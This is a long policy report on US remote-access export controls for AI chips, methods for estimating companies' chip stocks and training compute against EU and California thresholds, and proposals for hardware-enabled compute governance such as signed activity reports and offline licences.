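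A customer is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China and Hong Kong. So Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore is restricted, but a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent is not, even if all its engineers work in Shenzhen. The control also covers indirect access, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a Singaporean reseller. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers.

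An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between connected sites. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This could especially affect the large clouds that design custom chips, since they commonly move work between sites. If BIS considers all of Google's foreign data centres linked, the limit could apply to its combined Chinese business across them. But a Chinese company that rents from ten unconnected local operators could use up to the limit at each one.

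That difference makes the control stricter for training than for inference. A large training run needs its chips to exchange data constantly, while separate sites can each run a copy of a finished model. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis has predicted that Chinese developers may train at home and run their models overseas.

The control also applies to chips that left the United States before the rule existed. Suppose a Malaysian operator imported GPUs in 2025 for European customers and wants to rent them to a Chinese company in 2027. If the rental would take its Chinese business above the limit, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if it bought the GPUs second-hand. BIS reviews applications case by case.

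Google's exemption from the five-country licence does not cover the remote-access control. If Google plans to rent too many TPUs in Singapore to Chinese companies, it needs a licence, just as a Singaporean operator would.

### The deadline and the exception

Data centres that already served restricted customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The Bureau of Industry and Security says those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for Google, which regularly sends new chips abroad, but weaker for a small operator that already has all the GPUs it needs and could keep renting them out until they wear out.

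Many operators are already acting despite the uncertainty. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. The new licence requirement for Southeast Asian countries probably caused some of these delays and cancellations, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the remote-access control alone.

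BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. This exception is hard to check. Alibaba, for example, runs a huge online shop and develops large language models, and the same chips can be used for both. A cloud company that rents out whole servers may know only what the customer says it is running. Morrison Foerster also considers it unclear how the exception fits with the 90-day deadline.

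The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method for adding up computing power as key issues to raise. It also calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies "contestable". BIS may not be able to settle every question by itself. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's report that they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

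### The threshold in chips

An operator converts the limit into a number of chips by dividing 12 million by the TPP of one chip. In August, the regulations set out the same method of addition for licence applications, according to CustomsMobile's copy.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | about 20,000 | about 600 |
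| Google Ironwood TPU | about 36,900 | about 325 |

These numbers are small compared with the tens of thousands of chips that a leading model requires. If all of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips had been H100s, their aggregate TPP would have been about 180 times the limit. Google designed Ironwood to run in groups of 256 or 9,216 chips. One group of 256 has an aggregate TPP of about 9.4 million, which is under the limit, but two groups together exceed it. A group of 9,216 has about 340 million, or 28 times the limit.

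A site that rents 340 Ironwoods to Chinese companies provides about 12.5 million aggregate TPP. If Google understated the chip's speed by only 5%, the calculated total would be about 11.9 million, and the site would appear not to need a licence.

The threshold also doesn't depend on how long the chips are rented. A Chinese company that rents 750 H100s for a year stays under the limit and gets 9,000 chip-months of computing. One that rents 7,500 H100s for a month gets only 7,500 chip-months, but its supplier needs a licence. BIS may have good reasons for this, because 7,500 chips can finish a large job much sooner, and officials can count chips more easily than hours. Still, a customer can do a great deal of computing below the limit by renting for longer, and BIS could close this gap with a second limit on total chip-hours.

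The limit may apply to each customer separately or to all of a site's restricted customers together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the total that a data centre provides to "companies". If each customer has its own limit, a site could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a licence. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power they provide to restricted customers from the rest, which suggests it expects BIS to count these customers as a group. Counting them that way is the safer choice for operators.

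### When the customer rents a model

Counting a customer's chips is easy if it reserves 500 of them, because the number is in the contract. It is much harder if the customer rents access to a finished model. The customer sends text to the cloud, pays by the token (a word or part of a word) and never learns which chips produced the answer. Thousands of customers may share the same chips, each for a fraction of a second at a time.

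People commonly use custom chips through an AI model. Users of Google's Gemini models may be using TPUs without knowing it. If OpenAI keeps its first chip for its own services, outsiders will use it only through a model.

BIS's wording could cover access to AI models, because the control applies to "direct or indirect access" to computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" a restricted company, and the rule is meant to limit running advanced models as well as training them. A reasonable argument against this reading is that BIS describes the problem as remote access to chips and servers, and someone who buys answers from a model controls neither. The same rule removed an export category for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so BIS does not seem to be using the rule to control the models themselves.

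If BIS counts model access, it will need a method for dividing up shared chips. Suppose a cloud company runs a model on 10,000 Ironwoods, and restricted customers account for 2% of the work over a month. Their average share is 200 chips, or about 7.4 million aggregate TPP, which is under the limit. During the busiest hour, their share might rise to 5%, which is 500 chips, or about 18.5 million aggregate TPP, and over the limit. If BIS counted every chip that could answer a restricted customer's request, a single Chinese customer would put the whole cluster over the limit.

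The average share makes the most sense because it measures the computing that customers actually receive. Cloud companies should calculate it from processing time rather than token counts, because a token from a large model can take far more computing than one from a small model. A company that designs its own chips and software can probably measure this quite precisely, although BIS would have to trust its records.

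The question becomes harder when one company runs the model and another owns the chips. Anthropic runs its models partly on rented TPUs. If a Chinese-owned company gained access to one of these models, Anthropic would see the customer and Google would see only Anthropic. The phrase "indirect access" suggests that Google would need to ask, but Google would depend on Anthropic for the answer. (Anthropic could refuse such customers altogether, which would be much simpler for both companies.)

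### Nvidia and Google as enforcers

Nvidia usually doesn't know who is using its GPUs after a cloud company has bought them, so it has to control rental through its customers. It has reportedly told them to keep their Chinese business below a set share of revenue. An auditor can check this in a company's accounts, but BIS's limit isn't based on revenue. If Nvidia set the share at 10%, a cloud company with annual revenue of $1 billion could earn $100 million from Chinese customers. Renting out 760 H100s, BIS's limit, for a year at $2 an hour brings in only about $13 million. The company could therefore rent out more than seven times BIS's limit and still meet Nvidia's.

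A revenue limit also depends on whom the cloud company counts as Chinese. Nvidia could investigate, but its record with Megaspeed is not encouraging. When it audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it couldn't find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. Even a complete count of the chips would not have shown who was renting them. Grunewald observes that in most of the alleged smuggling cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for and still got them.

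Nvidia enforces restrictions mainly by refusing to supply a customer. According to a Chosun Biz report cited by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has told the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. This keeps new chips from operators who serve Chinese companies, but also from everyone else in those countries, and it doesn't affect the GPUs already installed there.

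Google has much better information about the TPUs in its own cloud. It knows which account is using each chip, for how long and who is paying, and it can suspend the account remotely. This also makes its legal position clearer, because the control depends on what an exporter knows. Under the export rules, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable. Nvidia can plausibly say that it didn't know what a customer's customer was doing, but Google would struggle to say that about a company it bills every month.

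The drawback is that Google earns money from every customer it accepts. Nvidia also profits from sales to companies like Megaspeed, but an operator like Google decides each month whether to keep serving a doubtful customer, and nobody outside the company sees that decision. The temptation to keep such customers is fairly weak at present, because demand for TPUs is strong enough that Google could probably rent the chips to somebody else, and it could lose the right to export its own hardware over a violation. The temptation would be stronger if demand fell and chips stood idle.

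To find out who controls a customer, Google needs company records and staff who can read them, just as a bank does when it opens an account. Technical data can show that a Singaporean start-up is using 2,000 TPUs, but not that a Chinese company secretly controls the start-up.

Google will lose part of this advantage as TPUs move into other companies' data centres. When Oracle rents out TPUs, it knows who is using them, but Google may not. Google would then need contract terms for its buyers. It could improve on a limit based on revenue share by setting the limit in aggregate TPP and requiring buyers to report the total.

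### Data centres inside the United States

The new control almost certainly does not apply to chips that stay in the United States, even though the rule refers to data centres "wherever located" and Stan reports that suppliers need a licence for a data centre "anywhere". BIS can only require the licence when somebody exports a chip, moves it between foreign countries or transfers it within one. Amazon would do none of these by installing a Trainium chip in Indiana and renting it to a Chinese company.

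Explanations from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) itself support this reading. The rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and the accompanying press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the aim is to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries. In May, the Carnegie Endowment noted that such rentals were legal even inside the United States. On 4 December, after the new rule took effect, Nanos and colleagues wrote that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

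A US site might still count towards the limit if it is linked to a foreign one. Suppose Google rents the same Chinese company 200 Ironwoods in Singapore and another 200 in Ohio, and the two sites share work. Neither site reaches the limit of about 325 chips, but together they exceed it. BIS could argue that Google needs a licence for the chips in Singapore, because the definition of linked data centres, as Morrison Foerster describes it, does not exclude US sites. Google could avoid this by serving the customer entirely from Ohio.

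This leaves a large gap for custom chips. Under this rule, Amazon could rent all its Trainium chips in Indiana to a Chinese company without a licence. The distance would hardly matter, because a training run can take weeks and commands would be delayed by only a fraction of a second. Sanctions and other laws may still rule out particular customers, and Amazon can turn down any customer.

One argument for leaving the gap open is that US officials can more easily subpoena a company, inspect its data centre and order it to stop serving a customer in Indiana than in Malaysia. But they can do this only if they know about the customer, and the new control gives cloud companies no reason to report customers that use only US sites. The Remote Access Security Act could change this by letting BIS regulate remote access itself, so that a licence would no longer depend on a chip crossing a border.

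## Count the compute a firm holds and uses

An overseer may want to know how many chips a company holds, which limits the size of the models it could train, and how much arithmetic went into a given model, which determines whether several AI laws apply to that model. Outsiders usually have to estimate both. The most detailed public figures on chip stocks come from Epoch AI, which relies mostly on financial data. For Nvidia, it divides GPU revenue by the approximate price of a GPU. Google has no sales to report for the TPUs it keeps, so Epoch AI uses what Google pays its design partner instead. A single training run is harder to estimate because companies rarely report what they spend on one model.

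### Counting chips that a company sells

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts from the revenue that Nvidia reports every quarter. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia took $102.3 billion for data-centre computing products, excluding networking. Epoch AI divides each quarter's revenue between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, and then divides by an average price:

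chips shipped = revenue from a chip model ÷ average price

Nvidia doesn't publish its prices, so Epoch AI uses a range, which in 2024 was $25,000 to $32,000 for the H100 and the closely related H200. Revenue of $10 billion would mean 400,000 chips at the lower price and about 312,000 at the higher one.

Nvidia has given outsiders one good chance to test this method. Jensen Huang disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million GPUs of the H100's generation and six million of the next one, Blackwell, outside China. He counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so taking his figure literally would double the actual count of three million. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million for the H100's generation, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million for Blackwell, about 15% too low.

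Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns the chips to owners by combining Nvidia's remarks about its largest customers with analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. It attributes about 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% to Oracle. Large buyers pay less per chip, so Epoch AI raises their chip counts by 3% to 6%.

Smaller owners' chips are sometimes easier to count. CoreWeave, a cloud company that mostly rents out Nvidia GPUs, published its number of GPUs in the filing for its stock market listing and reports its power capacity every quarter. Epoch AI checked its estimate for CoreWeave by calculating how much rent the GPUs should have earned in 2025, which came to $4.93 billion. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

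### Counting chips that a company designs for itself

Epoch AI starts its TPU estimate from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in 2025. Roughly 65% of that, or about $13 billion, came from custom accelerators and the rest from networking. Google probably accounted for around 90% of the accelerator revenue, or $12 billion.

The price per chip is even less certain than Nvidia's, because only one customer paid it. Epoch AI adds up what a TPU costs to make, including the die, memory, packaging and testing, and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

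price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

An Ironwood costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make. Google would pay $10,000 for it at a gross margin of 50%, $12,500 at 60%, and about $14,300 at 65%. Epoch AI's central estimate of the price is $12,000, which agrees with two other reports, but one research firm put it at $8,000. If Google had spent the whole $12 billion on Ironwoods, it would have bought a million at Epoch AI's price and 1.5 million at the research firm's. But it also bought older, cheaper TPUs, and took delivery of about two million chips in total.

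These extra steps make the result less certain. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the estimate for sixth-generation TPUs shipped in the last quarter of 2024 is about 173,000, with a 90% interval from 32% below to 39% above. For Nvidia's H100 and H200 in the same quarter, the interval is narrower, from 15% below the estimate to 17% above it.

The TPU estimate may also get harder to make. In 2024, Broadcom had two main customers for custom accelerators, Google and Meta. Meta disclosed that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom, so Epoch AI could subtract that amount and assign the rest to Google. Broadcom now also ships chips for Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constellation Research, so overestimating one customer's share means underestimating another's.

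Amazon's outside partners earn much less from Trainium, so estimates can't be based on a figure like Broadcom's revenue. Epoch AI originally used satellite images and company statements about two large Amazon sites that serve Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. It estimated that the sites held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips this was, and published a total of 2.5 million. In February 2026, Amazon told investors that it had "landed" 1.4 million. Epoch AI corrected its estimate in March, according to its *Changelog*.

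The original estimate was almost 80% too high. It was one of the few without a confidence interval, and the January data had only a note that Epoch AI was "relatively confident" of a total above two million. A Morgan Stanley forecast based on TSMC's packaging capacity had been much closer, with 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for 2025 alone. This is some evidence that overseers would count custom chips more accurately at the factory than from satellite or aerial images.

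Epoch AI also checks its totals against the supply chain. It calculates the wafers, memory and packaging that its chip counts would have required and compares the results with estimates of supply, as described in its *AI chip components documentation*. According to its *FAQ* on those components, its annual figures agree with those of several independent analysts. That is reassuring, although analysts who all rely on the same Broadcom earnings calls can make the same mistake.

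Very little data is available on other custom chips. Meta has disclosed only that it has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips, and Microsoft has published little about how many Maia chips it uses. Epoch AI leaves both out, and thinks all the chip families it omits, including those of several start-ups, probably provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

### The totals, and what they can miss

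The most recent full set of ownership estimates covers chips sold up to the end of 2025. The figures below are in H100-equivalents.

| Chips | Estimate | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| All chips that Epoch AI tracks | about 20 million | none given |
| Nvidia GPUs, all owners | over 12 million | none given |
| Five largest US owners together | about 14 million | none given |
| Google, all chips | about 5 million | none given |
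| Google's TPUs | almost 4 million | 3.1 to 4.5 million |
| Amazon's Trainium2 | about 930,000 | roughly 10% either way |
| CoreWeave | about 850,000 | 811,000 to 866,000 |
| xAI | about 550,000 | none given |
| Chinese companies, legal purchases | just over 1 million | none given |
| Nvidia GPUs smuggled into China, 2024 and 2025 | no single figure | 300,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that a figure lacks an interval only because nobody has built a probability model for it, not because the figure is exact.

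The totals also go out of date quickly. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power chip companies sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to about half of Google's total TPU stock at the end of 2025.

An overseer who combines these figures can easily count some chips twice. Nvidia's revenue already includes most smuggled GPUs, since somebody bought them before they crossed the border, so adding them to the world total would double-count them. TPUs pose a similar problem from 2026 onwards. Epoch AI credited every TPU to Google through 2025 but expects Anthropic to own 10% to 20% of the 2026 output. That would be around 600,000 Ironwoods, enough for the gigawatt of capacity that Broadcom has discussed supplying this year. A count based on Broadcom's revenue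 already includes these chips, so an overseer who adds the chips Anthropic reports without subtracting them from Google's would count them twice.

The count can also omit some chips and include others that are not yet running. The ownership figures leave out the $21 billion of inventory Nvidia held at the end of 2025. Other chips have left their designer but are still with a server maker or waiting for a building with enough power. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, if chips take three months to install. In September 2026, CRN reported that Broadcom's chief executive was unsure whether customers would deploy new chips on time.

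A count by location gives different results from a count by owner. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 is in China, roughly twice the share owned by Chinese companies in the table above. Smuggled chips, which the ownership figure leaves out, may explain part of the difference.

### Owning chips and using them

The companies that own the most chips do not always train the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than four million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used slightly less than half of the company's compute. Google rents out some of the rest and uses some for products such as search and advertising.

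Epoch AI often starts with electricity when it estimates how much compute a renter uses. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes converting the megawatts that OpenAI added each year into GPUs by assuming that OpenAI received Nvidia's models in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them. This is reasonable for a company that uses mostly Nvidia chips, but custom chips can provide a very different amount of computing from the same power. An H100 draws about 1,470 watts, including the server around it, so 100 megawatts runs 68,000 of them. An Ironwood draws 1,700 watts, so the same power runs about 59,000 of them, which count as 137,000 H100-equivalents. An outsider who knows the power supply but not the type of chip could misjudge the compute by a factor of two.

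### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

H100-equivalents compare chips only by their peak rate of 8-bit operations, so an Ironwood counts as 2.33 H100s. Other reasonable measures would rank the chips differently.

Number format can greatly change how many H100s a custom chip counts as. Most recent accelerators, including Ironwood and the H100, work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so Ironwood counts as 2.33 H100s in either format. Trainium3 is an exception. Amazon lists it at about 2,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits but only about 670 trillion at 16 bits, so it counts as 1.27 H100s at 8 bits and 0.68 at 16 bits. A company that trains in 16-bit numbers would get about half as much computing from its Trainium3 chips as it would expect from their 8-bit H100 count.

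Older chips can have the opposite problem. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed, which makes the chip count for less. Google's TPU v4 gains no speed from 8-bit numbers and counts as 0.14 of an H100 in Epoch AI's data. Comparing both chips at 16 bits would give 0.28. This hardly affects the totals because few of these chips are left to count.

Memory speed matters more for running finished models than for training them. To generate text, a chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, so a chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory spends much of its time waiting. Li found, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6 times. For training, where arithmetic is usually the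 bottleneck, Epoch AI considers H100-equivalents more accurate.

Peak speed also leaves out the network between chips. Nvidia's most common Blackwell system connects 72 GPUs with fast links, while Google can connect 9,216 Ironwood chips this way. Both companies can join these groups into larger clusters, but a training run falls further below its theoretical speed the more often it has to send data over the slower links between groups. A million H100-equivalents spread over hundreds of small sites would be much less useful for training one large model than a million in one place, although both would count the same in Epoch AI's measure.

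Benchmarks can fill in some of this. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that, in tests on a large open model, Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300, which have similar peak speeds. That is useful to a buyer, but performance per dollar depends on prices as well as speed, so it can't replace the 2.33 in the conversion. An overseer would need performance per chip, for both training and running models.

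### Two ways to count a training run

The compute used in a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers. There are two standard ways to estimate the total, and a developer can normally use both.

The first needs only the size of the model and the amount of data:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. For each token of training text, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.2 × 10^25 operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these only the parameters in use count.

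The other method starts from the hardware:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve on average. It is always below 100% because chips wait for data from memory or from each other, and a large run stops whenever important equipment fails.

If the inputs are right, the two methods should roughly agree. They can still differ if the developer saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. In the extreme case, this adds two operations per parameter per token, which raises the 6 in the formula to 8. The hardware would then perform 9.6 × 10^25 operations to train the same model.

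### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and must assess and reduce the risks the model poses. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26.

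The laws also count compute used outside the main training run. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. The preamble to the EU act also mentions the generation of synthetic training data. If the 200-billion-parameter model writes 100 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning, at two operations per parameter for each token, that adds 4 × 10^25 operations. This raises its total from 7.2 × 10^25 to 1.12 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold.

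Much of this extra work consists of running a model, which companies can do on inference chips. Google now makes separate TPUs for different kinds of work, and an overseer who counted only the training chips could miss a large part of the company's compute.

The definitions also differ slightly in which operations they count. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU act counts only floating-point ones, so work a chip does in 8-bit whole numbers would count in California but, on a plain reading, not in the EU. Neither law distinguishes between short and long numbers, so an 8-bit floating-point operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

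About 16,000 H100s running at 40% of their 8-bit peak would reach the 10^26-operation threshold in 90 days, and about 1,600 would reach the 10^25 threshold. The larger number is around 0.3% of Google's stock of compute. Epoch AI's interval for Google's TPUs alone spans 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than 80 times that number. Counting chips is enough to establish that a small company couldn't have trained a model above the threshold, but not whether Google did.

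### A run on 10,000 Ironwoods

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 Ironwoods for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 40% utilisation.

| Number format | Peak speed of one chip | Total operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,307 trillion a second | about 7.2 × 10^25 | yes | no |
| 8-bit | 4,614 trillion a second | about 1.4 × 10^26 | yes | yes |

The chips, the building and the dates are the same in both rows, but California's law would cover the model only in the second row. If the chips spent half their time on each format, again at 40% of each format's peak, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^26.

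The two rows describe different amounts of work. Training the 200-billion-parameter model on 60 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^25 operations in either format. With 8-bit numbers, the cluster would finish in 45 days, or process 120 trillion tokens in 90. A developer who knows the model and the data can therefore calculate the total whichever format is used, but an outsider who knows only the chips and the dates can't tell which total is right.

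The number format can also cause honest mistakes. Engineers often quote utilisation against the 16-bit peak, even when part of a run uses 8-bit numbers. If an official multiplies that figure by the 8-bit peak, the result will be twice the true total. Any report that gives utilisation should also give the peak speed used to calculate it.

Legislators could have avoided some of this by weighting each operation by the length of its numbers, as BIS does in TPP. The two rows would then have the same total, because the 8-bit run performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long. But the count would then depend on the number format as well as the model and its data, so a developer could halve it by switching formats.

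### What an outsider can check

An outsider who doesn't know the utilisation can still set an upper limit on the compute used. Ten thousand Ironwoods running continuously for 90 days can't perform more than 3.6 × 10^26 operations, so a developer's report of a higher figure must contain an error. The limit is too loose to show whether this run passed 10^26 operations. It would do so at 28% of the 8-bit peak or 56% of the 16-bit peak, and a real run could reach either level.

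If a developer reports the size of the model, the amount of training data, the number of chips and the dates of the training run, an outsider can check these figures against each other. The outsider can calculate the operations needed from the model size and the data, then divide by the number the chips could have performed at full speed in that time to get the implied utilisation. A utilisation of 110% would be impossible, and one of 5% would need an explanation.

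This test reveals more when outsiders know the chip well. Many companies have trained models on H100s, so an outside engineer can say whether 40% utilisation is normal. The TPU is becoming better known as more companies use it. When only the designer uses a chip, as with OpenAI's first, nobody else can say whether 25% is poor, normal or invented. If the designer also keeps the chip's peak speed private, outsiders can't calculate the utilisation.

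Financial records such as Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing can show a lot about how much a firm computes, but almost nothing about any one model. The filing shows a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Less than a third of it went on serving customers. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^26 operations in 8-bit numbers would cost about $70 million, less than 1% of the half-year bill. The research budget also pays for experiments, failed runs and models that are never released.

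Google's accounts contain even less, since Google doesn't send itself a bill for TPUs.

The EU act requires developers to document the computing resources and time used to train a model, as well as its known or estimated energy use. The energy figure could help check the reported computing resources, because the electricity supplier also measures energy use. But if a developer doesn't know how much energy a model took, the act lets it estimate the figure from the computing resources, and that estimate can't be used to check them.

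Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies already know how much compute they used to train each model and could publish the totals right away. This would burden them very little and would replace a lot of guesswork. But a total would be hard to check without the size of the model and the amount of data, and many developers keep both secret for commercial reasons.

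### Mixed fleets and the owner's records

A developer may train a model on TPUs, generate data for it on Trainium and fine-tune it on Nvidia GPUs. To add up the hardware totals, it has to choose a number format, a peak speed and a utilisation figure for each type of chip. Two developers who make different choices could report different totals for the same amount of training. A chip with little memory may also have to repeat calculations whose results a chip with more memory can store, so the same model may take more operations on the chip with less memory.

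Calculating training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data avoids most of these differences. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 60 trillion tokens has the same total on any chip. Custom chips therefore make reports less comparable mainly when regulators accept totals calculated from hardware use. A regulator could ask every developer for the total based on the model and data, with a separate count for each stage of training, and use the hardware figures only as a check. For each type of chip, the developer would report the number of chips, the hours they ran, the number format and the peak speed.

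A company that designs, owns and uses its chips is in the best position to report how much compute it holds and uses. When Google trains a Gemini model, its scheduling software records which TPUs ran the job and for how long, and its engineers can calculate how many operations the program required. They also know the chip's true peak speed and how often the run stopped. When Anthropic rents Trainium chips from Amazon, Amazon has the records of chips and hours, and Anthropic has the records of the model and data. The two companies would have to combine their records to produce an equally complete report.

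The correction to the Trainium estimate shows how valuable internal records can be. Epoch AI had studied satellite images, analysts' reports and public statements, but one sentence from Amazon allowed a better estimate than all of them. Epoch AI still had to guess whether "landed" meant that the chips were running or only that they had arrived, while a regulator with the power to require reports could have asked Amazon.

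## Build controls into the hardware

When a company designs, owns and uses its own chips, an overseer who wants to know how much computing it has done usually has to ask the company. Some researchers would prefer chips that record this themselves, or that stop working when their owner lacks permission. These functions are called hardware-enabled mechanisms, and engineers can build them into the chip, its firmware (the low-level code that runs on the device) or the equipment around it. The location checks that Nvidia now offers are a simple example.

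Some of these mechanisms could build on features that Nvidia's H100 already has, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Nvidia fuses secret keys into each H100 during manufacture. At start-up, secure boot checks that the firmware carries Nvidia's signature, and the chip can then show an outside computer which firmware it is running. The chip also has counters for arithmetic operations, data transfers and power. Nvidia built these functions for security in shared clouds and for debugging. A regulator could use them to enforce rules because the GPU's owner can't replace the firmware without Nvidia's signature.

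### Signed reports and offline licences

A chip could sign reports of its own activity. At the start of a training job, the server's processor and the AI chip would use their keys to sign a record of the software they had loaded, and then of any code and data that followed. An auditor could later compare the developer's full logs with these signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) names two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, that were working on such records for model training. Firmware could also sign the totals from the chip's counters to report how much computing the chip had done.

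Neither part is ready for a large training run. In April 2025, Nvidia's early version of the underlying security feature covered a single server, while training a leading model takes thousands. Ansari considers the existing counters the cheapest way to measure computing but also the weakest, because Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Signed reports can't stop a developer from running another program unrecorded, so an auditor would also need a complete list of the developer's chips and an explanation for any hours that no report covered.

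An offline licence works more like prepaid credit. The chip meters its own work, and slows down or switches off when it has done as much as the licence allows. The owner then needs a new licence from whoever authorises the chip's use. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, since the owner can bring the licence to it. The method therefore suits smuggled chips, which officials may be unable to switch off remotely. Ansari describes a version from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. Intel has already sold a similar product, in which customers pay to unlock features of a processor.

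Petrie and Aarne think that modified firmware could add a licence check to existing accelerators. A regulator could then refuse to renew a licence until auditors had received satisfactory activity reports. But the owner would have to install the new firmware. Many devices can block a return to older firmware, but this doesn't help if the owner never updates. An attacker may also be able to defeat secure boot by briefly changing the voltage as the chip checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without protection against this, the check can wrongly succeed and let unsigned firmware run.

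### Limits on how many chips can work together

Training a leading model requires fast links between chips, so an overseer could let chips work normally in small groups but slow the links between groups. Ansari describes a proposal, which began with a BIS request for comment, to limit each chip's communication outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte a second, compared with the 900 gigabytes a second that the H100's fast links carry.

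One way to enforce such a limit is to encrypt the traffic so that only approved chips can read it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that this could also protect a model from theft. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything on an H100's fast links would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and that encrypting all traffic to and from its memory would take about 11%.

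A limit written for Nvidia's systems could be almost useless on TPUs. For example, a rule might allow fast links only within a single group of chips. Running at 40% of their 8-bit peak for 90 days, the 72 linked GPUs in Nvidia's most common Blackwell system would perform about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, roughly 1% of the threshold in California's law. Under the same assumptions, a full group of 9,216 Ironwood TPUs would perform about 1.3 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. The limit should therefore apply to the group's total computing power.

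Developers are also learning to train models over slower connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small, and it is unclear whether the method can work for the largest ones. But a limit on links would take years to reach the market and could be much less effective by then.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

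FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, adds a small separate computer to monitor the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this computer as a "guarantee processor" that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the chip and its memory. The processor encrypts and signs the data that leaves the enclosure, and it can optionally enforce rules. It can also combine its records with those of other enclosures, so that developers can make verifiable claims about a job that runs on many chips.

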